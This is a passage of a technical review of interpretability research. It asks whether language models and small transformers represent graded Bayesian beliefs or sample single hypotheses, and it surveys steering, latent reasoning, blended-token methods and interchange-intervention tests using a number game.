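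The wide output is harder to classify. Sarfati and colleagues describe its variance as large but don't say how many peaks it has. Its width alone cannot identify a mixture, because an observer who pools equal numbers from both distributions and assumes a single bell curve also gets a standard deviation of 224. Comparing the probability of 500 with the probability of 300 helps distinguish a mixture from a single bell curve.

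| Output with a mean of 500 | Standard deviation | Peaks | Probability of 500 divided by probability of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mixture of 300 and 700 | 224 | 2 | 0.27 |
| One hypothesis at 500 | 100 | 1 | 7.4 |
| One wide hypothesis at 500 | 224 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Averaged scores, uneven tails (explained below) | 195 | 1 | 2.6 |

The last row comes from simple arithmetic. Leaving aside the network's final rescaling, the halfway state gives every number the average of its two scores. Because scores are logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant, averaging them amounts to multiplying the two probabilities and taking the square root:

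p(x) ∝ √(p₃₀₀(x) · p₇₀₀(x))

For two exact bell curves with a standard deviation of 100, the result is a bell curve with the same standard deviation, centred on 500. Straight steering could therefore produce the answer expected of a single hypothesis even if the network had no representation of 500.

Now suppose that each original output puts 99% of its probability in a bell curve and spreads the other 1% evenly over all 1,000 numbers. The same calculation still gives one peak, but this small change in the tails nearly doubles the standard deviation, to about 195. The output looks much more like a mixture if we measure only its spread, although the network still hasn't weighed 300 against 700. The final rescaling would change these numbers, so this example shows what can happen but doesn't explain the measured width.

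The success of curved steering also shows only that the model's state determines its output, not what the model does when it is uncertain between 300 and 700. The curve passes through the average state of runs in which the model really had seen numbers around 500, so putting the model in that state should make it predict numbers around 500. The states just after a jump would be better evidence, because the model reached them without steering while it was uncertain. Plotting its full predictions in those states, separately for each run, would show whether they have one peak or two.

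### Steering into unfamiliar states

Steering in a straight line can also make a network appear to jump between hypotheses. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average states for the seven answers form a loop in the order of the week. The model's outputs form a similar loop, because the model gives most of the probability to one day and most of the rest to the days next to it.

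They moved the state from one day to another in 50 steps. Along the loop, probability passed smoothly through the days in between. Along a straight line across the inside of the loop, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. In some of their tasks, words unrelated to the question became more probable near the midpoint than any single correct type of answer.

The same network appears to switch between discrete hypotheses when steered along the straight line and to vary its belief continuously when steered along the loop, so a researcher's conclusion could depend on which path they tried. The transitions along the loop are also averaged over 16 prompts, so they could look smooth even if the belief changes suddenly at different points on different prompts.

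Steering along a straight line does work when the model's natural states lie on that line. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) trained small two-layer transformers to add a hidden number k, inferred from examples such as "5, 9" and "3, 7". The internal states for different values of k lay almost entirely along a line, and a state between two of them gave roughly the intermediate value of k. A network steered halfway between the states for adding 2 and adding 6 should therefore add about 4, whereas a mixture of the two hypotheses would favour adding 2 or adding 6.

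Unfamiliar states can mislead because training constrains a network only on states it reaches from real text. Outside that range, the later layers still produce an output, but training hasn't made that output express a sensible belief. In Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, steering too strongly gave an average of 0.5, which could be mistaken for an evenly balanced posterior. Steering across the boundary of a stable region could look like commitment to one hypothesis, because the output changes suddenly there.

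Some of these failures can be detected. Wurgaft and colleagues measure the probability that the model gives to words outside the set of possible answers, and a rise in it suggests that the network has left its normal range. An experimenter who compares only yes with no, or only one weekday with another, would miss this rise. The check is not enough for the number task, where the wide distributions could consist entirely of valid numbers. There, the experimenter also has to compare the steered state with states that the model reaches without steering when the evidence is mixed.

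## Reasoning step by step: one candidate or several at once

A model that reasons in writing can act as a sampler even if every forward pass computes a graded posterior, because the software picks a token at random between passes.

### A written step as a draw

Suppose a language model plays the number game, has seen 16, and writes out its reasoning before it answers. After the words "The rule is", one forward pass gives "powers of two" a probability of 0.581, "squares" 0.349 and "even numbers" 0.070. This example treats each phrase as a single token. The software picks "squares". Every later pass then has "The rule is squares" in its input, and if the model treats that statement as true, its probability that 36 belongs to the set rises from 0.419 to 1. If the software picks "powers of two" instead, the probability falls to 0.

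Write x for the question, r for the written reasoning and a for the answer. The model's overall probability for an answer is a sum over everything it might have written:

p(a|x) = Σ p(r|x) p(a|x, r), with the sum running over all possible reasoning texts r

A single run draws one chain of reasoning r and answers from p(a|x, r) alone. The model and its decoding procedure together behave like the one-sample sampler, with the written reasoning as the sampled hypothesis.

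At a temperature of 0.6, a common setting for reasoning models, the draws no longer match the posterior. The model draws the three rules with probabilities 0.687, 0.293 and 0.020. At temperatures near 0, it becomes a best-guess system. A model can also keep several candidates available to later passes by writing "probably powers of two, but squares are possible", or it can retract what it wrote.

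For a written step to count as the draw, changing it must also change the answer. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes three reasons why written reasoning might help: the content of the text, the hidden states behind it, and the extra computation. If the hidden states have settled on an answer before the model writes anything, the choice was made before the text. Wang cites evidence that hidden states can be used to predict whether an answer will be correct before the text shows it, and that on some tasks, replacing written steps with meaningless filler tokens preserves much of their benefit. He favours hidden states as the default explanation, but concedes that most experiments change the text and the amount of computation together.

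### Counting votes

A user can run the same question many times and take the most common answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) calls this method *self-consistency* and reports that it beat a single greedily decoded chain of reasoning on all four models tested.

As the number of runs grows, the share that output yes for 32 approaches 0.651, so the tally estimates the posterior predictive from samples. Taking the majority vote then discards that estimate and keeps only the more probable answer. The probability of a yes is 0.651 for one run, 0.720 for a majority of 3, 0.853 for a majority of 11, and close to 1 for a majority of 101.

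The majority answer can still differ from the answer the most probable rule gives. In the version of the number game where the even-numbers rule has five times the prior probability of either other rule, powers of two is the most probable rule, at 0.455, and it excludes 36. But 54.5% of runs draw one of the other two rules, which both include 36, so a majority vote over many runs accepts it.

Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, build a method on this difference. It favours answers that many plausible lines of reasoning support, whereas earlier methods favour individually probable combinations of reasoning and answer. In the number game, the chance of yes for 36 starts at 0.545. Suppose each method squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The earlier methods square the probability of each rule with its answer, which lowers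 the chance of yes to 0.419. The new method squares the total probability of each answer, which raises it to 0.590.

Voting across runs reduces only the error from random sampling. If the model's posterior is wrong, every run samples from the same wrong distribution, so adding runs won't correct that mistake.

### Thoughts that stay as vectors

The draw happens because the software must turn a distribution into one token. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) left that step out in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Their method, Coconut, feeds the model's final hidden state back in as the next input without turning it into a word. They call each such vector a continuous thought. Training begins with written reasoning, then replaces it with continuous thoughts one step at a time until all the written steps are gone.

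Their main test, ProsQA, consists of puzzles with invented words. For example, if Rex is a dax, all daxes are both wugs and zugs, and all wugs are blickets, is Rex a blicket or a gorple? The solver has to find a path through a network of such statements, most of which don't lead to the answer.

To see what a thought contained, Hao and colleagues made the model switch back to words after that thought and measured the probability it gave each possible next concept. In one puzzle about Alex, "lempus" was the most probable of four concepts after the first thought, at 0.33. After the second thought, "rorpus" was the most probable, at 0.87, although it can be reached only through one of the three concepts that had been less probable than "lempus". They conclude that thoughts hold several candidates at once and that the model searches breadth-first, following all branches one step at a time and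 dropping the bad ones later.

*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu and Hao, 2025) supports this theoretically by constructing a transformer in which each thought holds several branches of the search at once, whereas written reasoning must sample one path. If every concept has three successors and the answer is four steps away, a reasoner that picks at random at each step has a 1 in 81 chance of reaching it, while one that follows every branch reaches it in four steps. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) analyses how a simplified two-layer transformer learns to do this. The strength with which the model follows links stays bounded during training, so some weight remains on several paths.

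The weights that this kind of search puts on branches are a posterior only in a loose sense. The data in the number game leave the rule uncertain, but the statements in ProsQA determine the answer, so an ideal reasoner would be certain at once. The weight the model puts on several branches in ProsQA reflects computation it hasn't finished.

Comparisons in the Coconut paper also weaken the claim that the thoughts performed the search. All the models below started from GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019.

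| Training | ProsQA, correct | School arithmetic, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Question and answer only | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| Gradual replacement with thoughts (Coconut) | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Gradual removal of steps, no thoughts | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Gradual replacement with identical pause tokens | 96.6% | 24.1% |

On ProsQA, gradual training produced nearly all the improvement, whether or not the model used thoughts. The thoughts helped more in arithmetic, but written reasoning still did better there.

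### What happens to a blended word

Soft Thinking, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, needs no training. It takes the model's probability p_k for each possible next token and feeds back a weighted average of the tokens' input vectors e_k:

blended input = Σ p_k e_k

In the number game, the next input would be a mixture of "powers of two" (weight 0.581), "squares" (0.349) and "even numbers" (0.070). If each part influenced the network in proportion to its weight, the network's next prediction would be the weighted average of its predictions after each word alone. The network would then carry its posterior from one pass to the next without sampling a hypothesis.

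Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, tested whether QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, follows several candidates at once. At nearly a million reasoning steps, they compared the model's prediction after a blend of candidate words with its predictions after the most probable word alone and the second most probable word alone. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions and 0.69 for predictions with no overlap. The divergence was concentrated near 0 for the most probable word and was often close to the maximum for the second. They conclude that the network follows one candidate at a time.

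Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, examined the layers in between. They used the logit lens, which applies the network's final conversion into word probabilities to the hidden state at an earlier layer. From these probabilities they calculated the entropy, a measure of spread that is 0 when one word has all the probability. If a blend kept several candidates alive, they reasoned, the entropy should stay higher than in ordinary written reasoning. In QwQ-32B the two profiles were almost identical: high in the early and middle layers and near zero at the last. (The figure's caption gives 500 mathematics problems, an appendix only five.)

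The two kinds of reasoning could have produced different texts, so Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also replaced one blend with its most probable word every 50 steps, leaving everything before it unchanged. They then compared the hidden states with and without the replacement. The average cosine similarity was 0.996, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

However, the blends were close to single words. Their weights had an average entropy of only 0.18 nats, about the same as two words weighted 96 to 4. If the two word vectors are orthogonal and equally long, such a blend already has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with its top word at the input. The swap therefore barely changed the input, so a similar hidden state was to be expected.

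Low entropy also undermines the comparison by Wu and colleagues. The table shows the divergences for a network that averages perfectly, assuming the two words lead to predictions that don't overlap.

| Weights | Divergence from the top word's prediction | Divergence from the second word's |
|---|---|---|
| 96 to 4 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| 60 to 40 | 0.16 | 0.27 |

With typical blends, perfect averaging would look much like following one word.

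The logit lens can miss differences that are present in a layer. In the swap, its readings for the blend and the top word were closest in the middle layers and differed more at the last layer. But at a given position, the later layers can work only with what the middle layers pass on, so the difference at the last layer was already present in the middle ones, in a form the logit lens missed.

Both teams also tried more even blends. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave the top 3, 10 or 15 words equal weights, and by the middle layers the readings were again nearly the same as for the top word alone. An equal blend doesn't favour any word, so the network presumably got its preference from the earlier text. But with equal blends of three words, QwQ-32B solved only 94.0% of one set of mathematics problems, compared with 97.1% in ordinary reasoning, and its reasoning was about a quarter longer.

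Wu and colleagues built 60-to-40 blends of two words at points where the words led to different continuations. Words associated with both continuations appeared in the first two or three layers. After that, the heavier word's continuation dominated and the lighter one's faded. This is better evidence than the million ordinary steps, because a network that averaged would have kept both. It also suggests that the network follows its best guess rather than sampling, since the heavier word won as a rule, not just 60% of the time.

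The tendency seems to come from training. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fed equal blends of random words to Pythia-1B, a small open model. The entropy dropped sharply in the last layers but stayed high in a copy with random weights. The drop grew gradually across checkpoints saved during training.

These results are compatible with the graded beliefs found in small transformers. The experiments show how a network handles a blend, which is a vector that ordinary text never produces. Ambiguous text made of ordinary words could still lead the network to form a graded posterior.

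### Adding chance back

Wu and colleagues report that plain Soft Thinking scored below ordinary sampling in all three 32-billion-parameter models they tested. They say this is because each step greedily follows the top word, so the model never leaves its most confident path. But with QwQ-32B, greedy written reasoning averaged 82.6% over eight benchmarks, slightly more than sampling at 82.4%, while Soft Thinking averaged 80.1%. Greediness therefore can't be the whole explanation for that model, and something about the blends themselves must have lowered its score.

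Their remedy is to add random noise g_k, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each token's probability before forming the blend:

new weight of token k ∝ exp[(log p_k + g_k)/τ]

A smaller τ concentrates the weight on fewer tokens, but for any τ, token k gets the largest weight with probability exactly p_k. If the network mostly follows the token with the largest weight, the noisy method is close to ordinary sampling, which draws one candidate per step according to its probability. The noisy method scored 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points above ordinary sampling, so the other tokens in the blend may help a little, but such small differences are not strong evidence of parallel reasoning.

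### Taking the thoughts away

Coconut at least exposes the network to its thoughts during training. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used Coconut to train four models on ProsQA, from GPT-2 up to one with 1.7 billion parameters. They then deleted all the thoughts and checked which of the two offered answers each model assigned a higher probability. Accuracy fell from 93.3% to 92.3% in one model and from 98.7% to 98.0% in another, and did not fall in the other two.

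The probabilities of the concepts at each thought suggest why. In GPT-2 trained on written reasoning, the correct next concept dominated the early steps, and the final answer dominated only at the last one. In the Coconut version, the final answer dominated from the start. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that the model works out the answer while reading the question and then copies it through the thoughts. This fits the table in the Coconut paper, where a model trained without thoughts did nearly as well. Overall accuracy could hide some exceptions, though. In 17 of 500 puzzles, the model was right with its thoughts and wrong without them.

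Networks trained from scratch on a simplified version of the puzzles, with a vocabulary of 40 tokens, behaved differently. After each thought, the correct next concept had the highest probability, but the wrong neighbouring concepts kept a substantial share. Removing the thoughts cut a two-layer network's accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues stress that networks of every depth needed their thoughts, but averages over three training runs give a less uniform picture.

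| Layers | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.0% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 96.9% | 33.2% |
| 8 | 83.4% | 67.9% |
| 12 | 71.7% | 54.4% |

Deeper networks relied less on the thoughts and were less accurate. The length of the vectors mattered more than depth. Two-layer networks with vectors of 64 numbers or fewer got at most 65% right and hardly used their thoughts, while those with vectors of 384 numbers got 92% right. A vector presumably has to be long enough to hold several candidates.

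These results show that the small networks need their thoughts, but not that each thought must hold several candidates. A thought that held a single chosen concept would be just as necessary. The networks also learned to name the i-th concept on the path after i thoughts, so a network with no thoughts might name the wrong concept because it uses the number of thoughts to determine how far along the path its answer should be. To show that the alternatives matter, one would have to erase only the less probable concepts from a thought and check whether the network then fails on puzzles where the concept it first rated most probable was wrong.

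### Two readings of the same thought

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested Coconut and CODI, a related method that trains a model's hidden states to match those of a model that reasons in writing. They used yes-or-no questions to which repeated runs of the same model gave both answers. At each thought they measured the support for yes and for no and recorded the smaller of the two, which is 0.5 when support is equal and close to 0 when one answer dominates.

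Li and colleagues measured support for the two answers in two ways and got different results. When they scored the answers in the model's usual answer format, one dominated from the first thought. When they put the thought into a separate prompt and looked at the model's prediction for the next word, both answers kept considerable support until the last thought, when support for the weaker one dropped. They conclude that the output can lean towards one answer while the hidden state still carries the other.

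Their score is a flawed measure of competition because it is also high when a reading contains no information about the answer and so gives yes and no a probability of one half each. High scores from the separate prompt could therefore mean that the prompt extracted little from the thought. It would help to know whether the same prompt gives different readings for thoughts that lead to a confident yes and thoughts that lead to a confident no.

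The answer-format reading is consistent with the early commitment that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found, while the result from the separate prompt suggests the opposite. The two studies' findings also seem to conflict on whether the thoughts affect the answers. When Li and colleagues replaced a single thought with zeros, roughly 10% to 20% of answers to arithmetic problems changed in several of the models, and sometimes more. On common-sense questions, usually fewer than 10% changed.

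Much of this disagreement probably comes from the tasks. A model can learn a shortcut for solving ProsQA, whereas the Coconut paper also found that thoughts help in arithmetic. The interventions differ as well. A vector of zeros is another unfamiliar input, so the answer may change because the input disturbed the network rather than because the network lost a candidate.

### Planning a rhyme

Ordinary text offers a clearer example of a model holding several candidates at once. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". They broke the model's activations down into features, which are directions that each stand for a recognisable concept. At the line break, before the model had started the second line, features for "rabbit"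 and "habit" were both active.

The model normally wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the feature for "rabbit", it wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they injected a feature for "green", the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The interventions also changed the words before the last one, so the model had been using the planned word to build the line.

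A model that sampled only one hypothesis would have had only one of the two words active, so the result is evidence against full commitment at the line break. Unlike in the experiments with blends, the uncertainty arose from text that the model had read in the normal way. The result doesn't show a posterior, because that would require the strengths of the two features to match how often the model goes on to use each word. The choice may also become final only later, when the software samples the first words of the line and those words suit one ending better.

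### Asking for a list of hypotheses

If a model reasoning in writing tends to commit to one candidate, an obvious remedy is to tell it to write down several. Lin, Li and colleagues tried this in *Clarification Is Not Correction* (September 2026) on two Google models from 2025, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Each task began with an ambiguous request, such as help with a memo for "tomorrow's review", and a later message clarified the meaning. An answer failed if it didn't meet the clarified request.

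Pro and Flash both succeeded more often when the clarification came before the ambiguous request. Pro succeeded in 50.0% of tasks in that order and 42.8% in the reverse order, while Flash succeeded in 55.4% and 45.7%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a model settling on one reading too early and never fully dropping it, although they accept that a general preference for certain positions in the prompt could contribute. They infer the early commitment from behaviour and did not examine the models' internal states.

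They then told the models to keep track of one, three or five hypotheses.

| Hypotheses to track | Success, Pro | Success, Flash |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4.7% | 22.6% |
| Three | 10.7% | 5.8% |
| Five | 19.1% | 5.0% |

With more hypotheses, Pro scored higher and Flash scored lower. But if the tasks were comparable with those in the order experiment, Pro's best result with a list was still less than half its result without one, so a longer list only did less damage than a short one. Pro also judged all the answers, including its own.

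Listing hypotheses left more traces of the abandoned reading in the final answers than any other method tested, with an average score of 1.03 versus 0.18 for the plain conversation. A written list makes several candidates available to later passes but doesn't ensure that they update the weight given to each, and a rejected hypothesis stays in the text unless the model removes it. In a smaller test, telling the model to discard its earlier assumptions and start again from the clarified request raised the success rate from 17.5% to 27.5% and left no measurable traces of the old reading.

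## How to test a new network

The tests described so far rule out different things, and some rule out very little on their own.

| Test | What a clear result can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up yes answers over ten secret numbers | A system that chose a number and answers honestly, if the sum is far from 1 | Every other system |
| Long continuations that drift | Exact versions of both the sampler and the estimator | Approximate versions of both |
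| Copying a conversation partway through | A secret fixed before the split, if the copies disagree | What the network held instead |
| Averages over many people or prompts | A best-guess system | Sampler or estimator |
| Reading graded beliefs with a probe | Very little, if the probe can compute the belief itself | Whether the network uses the belief |
| Steering, averaged over prompts | A direction with no effect on the answers | Graded or all-or-nothing beliefs |
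| Changing the state and reading several probabilities on each run | One sampled hypothesis, and answers stored separately | A sampler with many samples |

The last test rules out the most alternatives, and the joint intervention by Mohammadpour and Franke is the closest published example. The procedure proposed below builds on it. Most of its parts come from published work, but no published study appears to have carried out the whole procedure.

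### Four systems and four measurements

Suppose the number game has only two equally common rules, powers of two and squares. After the example 16, the probability of powers of two is w = (1/6)/(1/6 + 1/10) = 0.625. The table shows what four systems would do if each can report a probability, assuming that irrelevant wording determines a sampler's draws, since a forward pass has no randomness of its own.

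| Measurement | Posterior estimator | One-sample sampler | Ten-sample sampler | Best-guess system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of yes to 32 on one fixed prompt | 0.625 | 0 or 1 | A multiple of 0.1, most often 0.6 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of that probability across rewordings | Near 0 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Yes to both 32 and 36, asked in separate copies of the same run | 23.4% | 0% | 21.1% | 0% |
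| Effect of a small change to the internal state | Both answers shift slightly, in opposite directions | Usually none, but occasionally both answers flip | Both answers shift, perhaps in steps of 0.1 | None, unless the rules were almost tied |

The copies are needed because, within a single conversation, a sampler and an estimator that updates on its own answers are equivalent.

The third row also gives an estimate of how many samples a network draws. On each rewording, multiply the probability of yes to 32 by the probability of yes to 36, then average the products. For a sampler with k samples, the average should be

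w(1 − w)(1 − 1/k)

With w at 0.625, this average is 0 for one sample, 0.117 for two and 0.211 for ten, and it approaches the estimator's 0.234 as the number of samples, k, grows. The estimate of k is less useful when k is large. If rewording shifts an estimator's probabilities by a standard deviation of 0.1 for reasons unrelated to sampling, the average drops to 0.224, and the estimator looks like a sampler that draws 23 samples. Repeating the measurement at several values of w helps, because the spread from sampling changes with w in a known way.

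### Swapping internal states

The claim that a network uses a weight such as w is a claim about its algorithm. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such claims are true. Under this theory, a simple algorithm describes a network only if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, turned this into an experimental method. They explain it with a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two, stores the result somewhere, then adds the third. The test is an interchange intervention:

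1. Run the network on a base input, such as (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on a source input, such as (4, 5, 6), and record the activations at the place where the first sum should be.
3. Run the base input again, replacing the activations at that place with the recorded ones.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction. The stored sum is now 4 + 5 = 9 and the third number is still 3, so the output should be 12.

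If the place held only the first number, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If it held the total, the output would be 15. This test is ordinary patching with a precise prediction of the output. If the output matches the prediction for the first sum on every pair of inputs, this shows that the place holds that sum and that the network uses it.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge how one sentence relates to another, using sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". A network based on BERT, a 2018 Google language model, answered 88% of the hardest test set correctly, and its internal states partly matched a logical algorithm that works through the sentence phrase by phrase. An older type of network answered 46% correctly and showed no such match.

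The usual score for these experiments is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the score compares only the most probable answers, it can't distinguish estimators from best-guess systems, because both give the same answer. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines approximate versions of the theory that allow any measure of distance between outputs, so an experimenter can compare the probabilities themselves.

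They also leave probability out of the theory, because the networks they study are deterministic. A posterior estimator still fits the theory easily, since the algorithm calculates w from its input like any other variable. A sampler fits only if the algorithm has another input that determines the draw, such as the wording or added noise. Anyone who claims that a network samples should therefore be able to identify that input, and changing it between runs should change the chosen rule.

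### The shared-weight test

With two rules, a single weight w determines the probability of yes for every number. It should be w for 2, 8 and 32, which only the first rule includes; 1 − w for 9, 25, 36 and 49, which only the second includes; 1 for 64, which both include; and 0 for numbers such as 22, which neither includes.

To test this, the experimenter needs prompts that produce different weights. Suppose some prompts begin with a marker meaning that squares are four times as common as powers of two. With the marker, w is 0.294 after the example 16, instead of 0.625. The experimenter copies the candidate state from a prompt with the marker into a run without it, and the result depends on what that state carries.

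| What the swapped state carries | 32 | 36 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant (answers stay as before) | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1 |
| A weight shared by all the answers | 0.294 | 0.706 | 1 |
| The answer for 32 only | 0.294 | 0.375 | 1 |
| A general tendency to say yes or no | 0.294 | 0.130 | Close to 1 |
| One sampled rule, on one run | 0 or 1 | 1 or 0 | 1 |
| One sampled rule, averaged over many source prompts | 0.294 | 0.706 | 1 |

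The answer for 32 alone does not distinguish the second row from the third or fourth. The answer for 36 does, because it has to rise by as much as the answer for 32 falls. The last row is identical to the second, so averaging over prompts before comparing the answers makes a sampler look like an estimator. On a single run, w can only be 0 or 1 in a committed state.

With two rules, the belief has only one degree of freedom, so the experimenter should replace the state along one direction and leave the rest unchanged. Replacing the activations for all the examples and the marker, at every layer, is the same as running the other prompt, so any network that answers correctly would pass, even one that stores a separate answer for every number. If replacing the state along one direction changes all the answers correctly, the network has a shared weight. If it doesn't, the network may still have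 a shared weight but encode it along a curve, so a failure is weaker evidence than a success.

### Order of work

1. **Choose a task with a known posterior.** The simplest choice is a small transformer trained on the two-rule game, where w can be calculated for every prompt. The number in question should come after the examples. A transformer that reads from left to right then reaches the end of the examples in a state that can't depend on the question. With a large language model, the prompt can name the rules and give their frequencies, but the model may still consider a third rule. If that rule is "even numbers", the probabilities for 32 and 36 minus the probability for 22 should equal 1, as 0.651 + 0.419 − 0.070 does in the three-rule game.
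2. **Measure single prompts before averages.** The probability of yes should come directly from the network's output scores, with written reasoning turned off, because a randomly chosen written step could itself be the draw. The experimenter then changes details that carry no evidence, such as names, spacing and the order of several examples, and records each result separately. A spread of zeros and ones suggests sampling only if the frequencies match the posterior.
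3. **Locate the state.** The natural place to start is the residual stream at the last example. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method that looks for a rotation of the activations after which some of the new coordinates behave like the algorithm's variables.
4. **Change it within its normal range.** The replacement values should come from real prompts with the desired weight. Steering too far can produce an even split or a sudden jump that has nothing to do with belief.
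5. **Check several outputs on each run.** The answers for 32, 36, 64 and 22 should all follow from the same w.
6. **Repeat at other layers and after the first output token.** If the network says yes to 32, an estimator's weight on powers of two should rise from 0.625 to 1 once it has read its own answer. A sampler that had already drawn powers of two should show no such change. The output text can be the same in both cases, so the comparison has to use the internal state just before and just after the answer.

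The search in step 3 can succeed too easily. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that some mapping between network and algorithm always exists if the mapping can be complicated enough. In its experiments, as the mappings became more complex, algorithms could be matched even to networks that couldn't do the task. The mapping should therefore be linear, or at least simple, and the experimenter should run the same search on an untrained copy of the network.

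The test also needs prompts that were not used in the search. X's study of four-state processes is a good example. X used 60% of the sequences for fitting, 20% for making choices and the last 20% only for the reported results, and froze the protocol before the final 15 training runs. He added some of the controls later and labelled them as later additions. He also replaced activations with random ones of the same size, which shows how much of an effect comes from disturbing the network at all.

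### How far is too far

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory does not specify which internal changes to test. States that come from real inputs have an advantage because the input and the algorithm together determine what they should mean. But swapping such a state into another run can still put the network in a state it doesn't normally reach, since the swap combines part of one run with the rest of another.

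*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) divides departures from the normal range into harmless ones, which don't affect later layers, and "pernicious" ones, which activate a hidden pathway. A hidden pathway is a part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs but affects the output after the change. In the number game, a large push might move the answers for 32 and 36 in opposite directions through a pathway that the network never uses to weigh the two rules. The shared-weight test would then succeed for the wrong reason.

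*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) shows one way to check whether an intervention has its effect merely by disrupting the network. The paper used steering, patching and added noise to study how Gemma 3, an open Google model, produces a statement of its own confidence. It compared each changed state with the original and with the natural differences between 3,000 trials. The changed vectors were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long as the originals, within the natural range of 0.90 to 1.11. The same changes at the next token position moved the activations about as far but had a very different effect on the stated confidence, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

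The comparison of directions is less reassuring, because the paper reports a cosine similarity above 0.99 between changed and original states, but the natural range starts at 0.997. For vectors of equal length, a similarity of 0.99 means a shift nearly twice as large as a similarity of 0.997, so a threshold of 0.99 is too loose to show that the changes stayed in range. A better test would measure the shift in each direction relative to how much the activations naturally vary in that direction, because a shift that is small compared with the whole vector can still be far outside the range in a direction where the activations vary little.

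### Control networks

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that researchers don't know which interventions on an ordinary trained network succeed for the right reason. They can know this for a network they built to follow a chosen algorithm. The procedure therefore needs at least two control networks, one built to estimate posteriors and one built to sample hypotheses, and it should classify both correctly before anyone applies it to a new network. Ideally, the person running the test wouldn't know which control is which.

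Training a network on the two-rule game would not make it a sampler, because the training penalty favours graded predictions. To get a sampler, the builder has to add randomness to the input, for example as random tokens at the start of each prompt, and train the network to use it.

The random tokens could be grouped in pairs, which the network would use as follows:

1. The first token of a pair proposes one of the two rules, each half the time.
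2. If the proposal is powers of two, accept it. If it is squares, accept it with probability (1/10)/(1/6) = 0.6, using the second token to decide.
3. If the proposal fails, move on to the next pair.

The accepted rule is powers of two with the correct probability, 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3) = 0.625, although no step calculates that number. With five pairs, every proposal fails only 0.03% of the time. The estimator should receive the same random tokens and learn to ignore them, so that the two networks differ only in what they do with the tokens.

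Training a network on the outputs alone would not guarantee that it learns this algorithm. It could calculate 0.625 and use the random tokens only at the end to choose a rule. Its answers would be the same, but its early layers would hold a graded posterior and its later layers a single rule. It would therefore pass the shared-weight test at one layer and look committed to one rule at another, which is why step 6 repeats the test. This kind of network would be a useful third control.

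Researchers can already train a network to follow a particular algorithm. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) applied the same interchange interventions to the network and the algorithm, and trained the network to respond as the algorithm did. *InterpBench* (2024) extended the method to parts of the network that the algorithm doesn't use, and produced 86 small transformers with known mechanisms. In its tests, the extended method gave networks the intended mechanism even in cases where the original failed.

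A network built this way may be tidier than one trained without such guidance. *InterpBench* checked that methods for finding mechanisms behaved similarly on its networks and on ordinary ones. The sampler and estimator controls would need a similar check, because a test that distinguishes two tidy networks might still miss a weight that an ordinary network spreads over many directions.

### Published candidates

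*More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, 2026) describes the closest thing to a ready-made estimator control, a 30-million-parameter transformer trained to imitate Tenenbaum's model of the number game. The training data were 100,000 synthetic games, each generated from one rule drawn from the prior, and included no calculated posteriors. On 51 new sets of examples, the network's probabilities for the numbers 1 to 100 correlated at 0.997 with the Bayesian model's.

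This shows that the network produces accurate posterior predictions, but it could do so without weights on the rules. Lake and colleagues coloured a plot of its internal states by the most probable rule, which can't show whether the less probable rules have any weight. The network also receives the examples and the number in question together, so its internal state may mix the two. The shared-weight test would work better on a version that reads that number last. Lake and colleagues have published their code, so such a version should be fairly easy to train.

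Adibi, Jafari and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transformers as In-Context Samplers* that a transformer can take a set of points in its prompt and generate a new point from roughly the same distribution. The prompt also includes a random starting point, so the randomness comes from the input, as it would in the proposed control.

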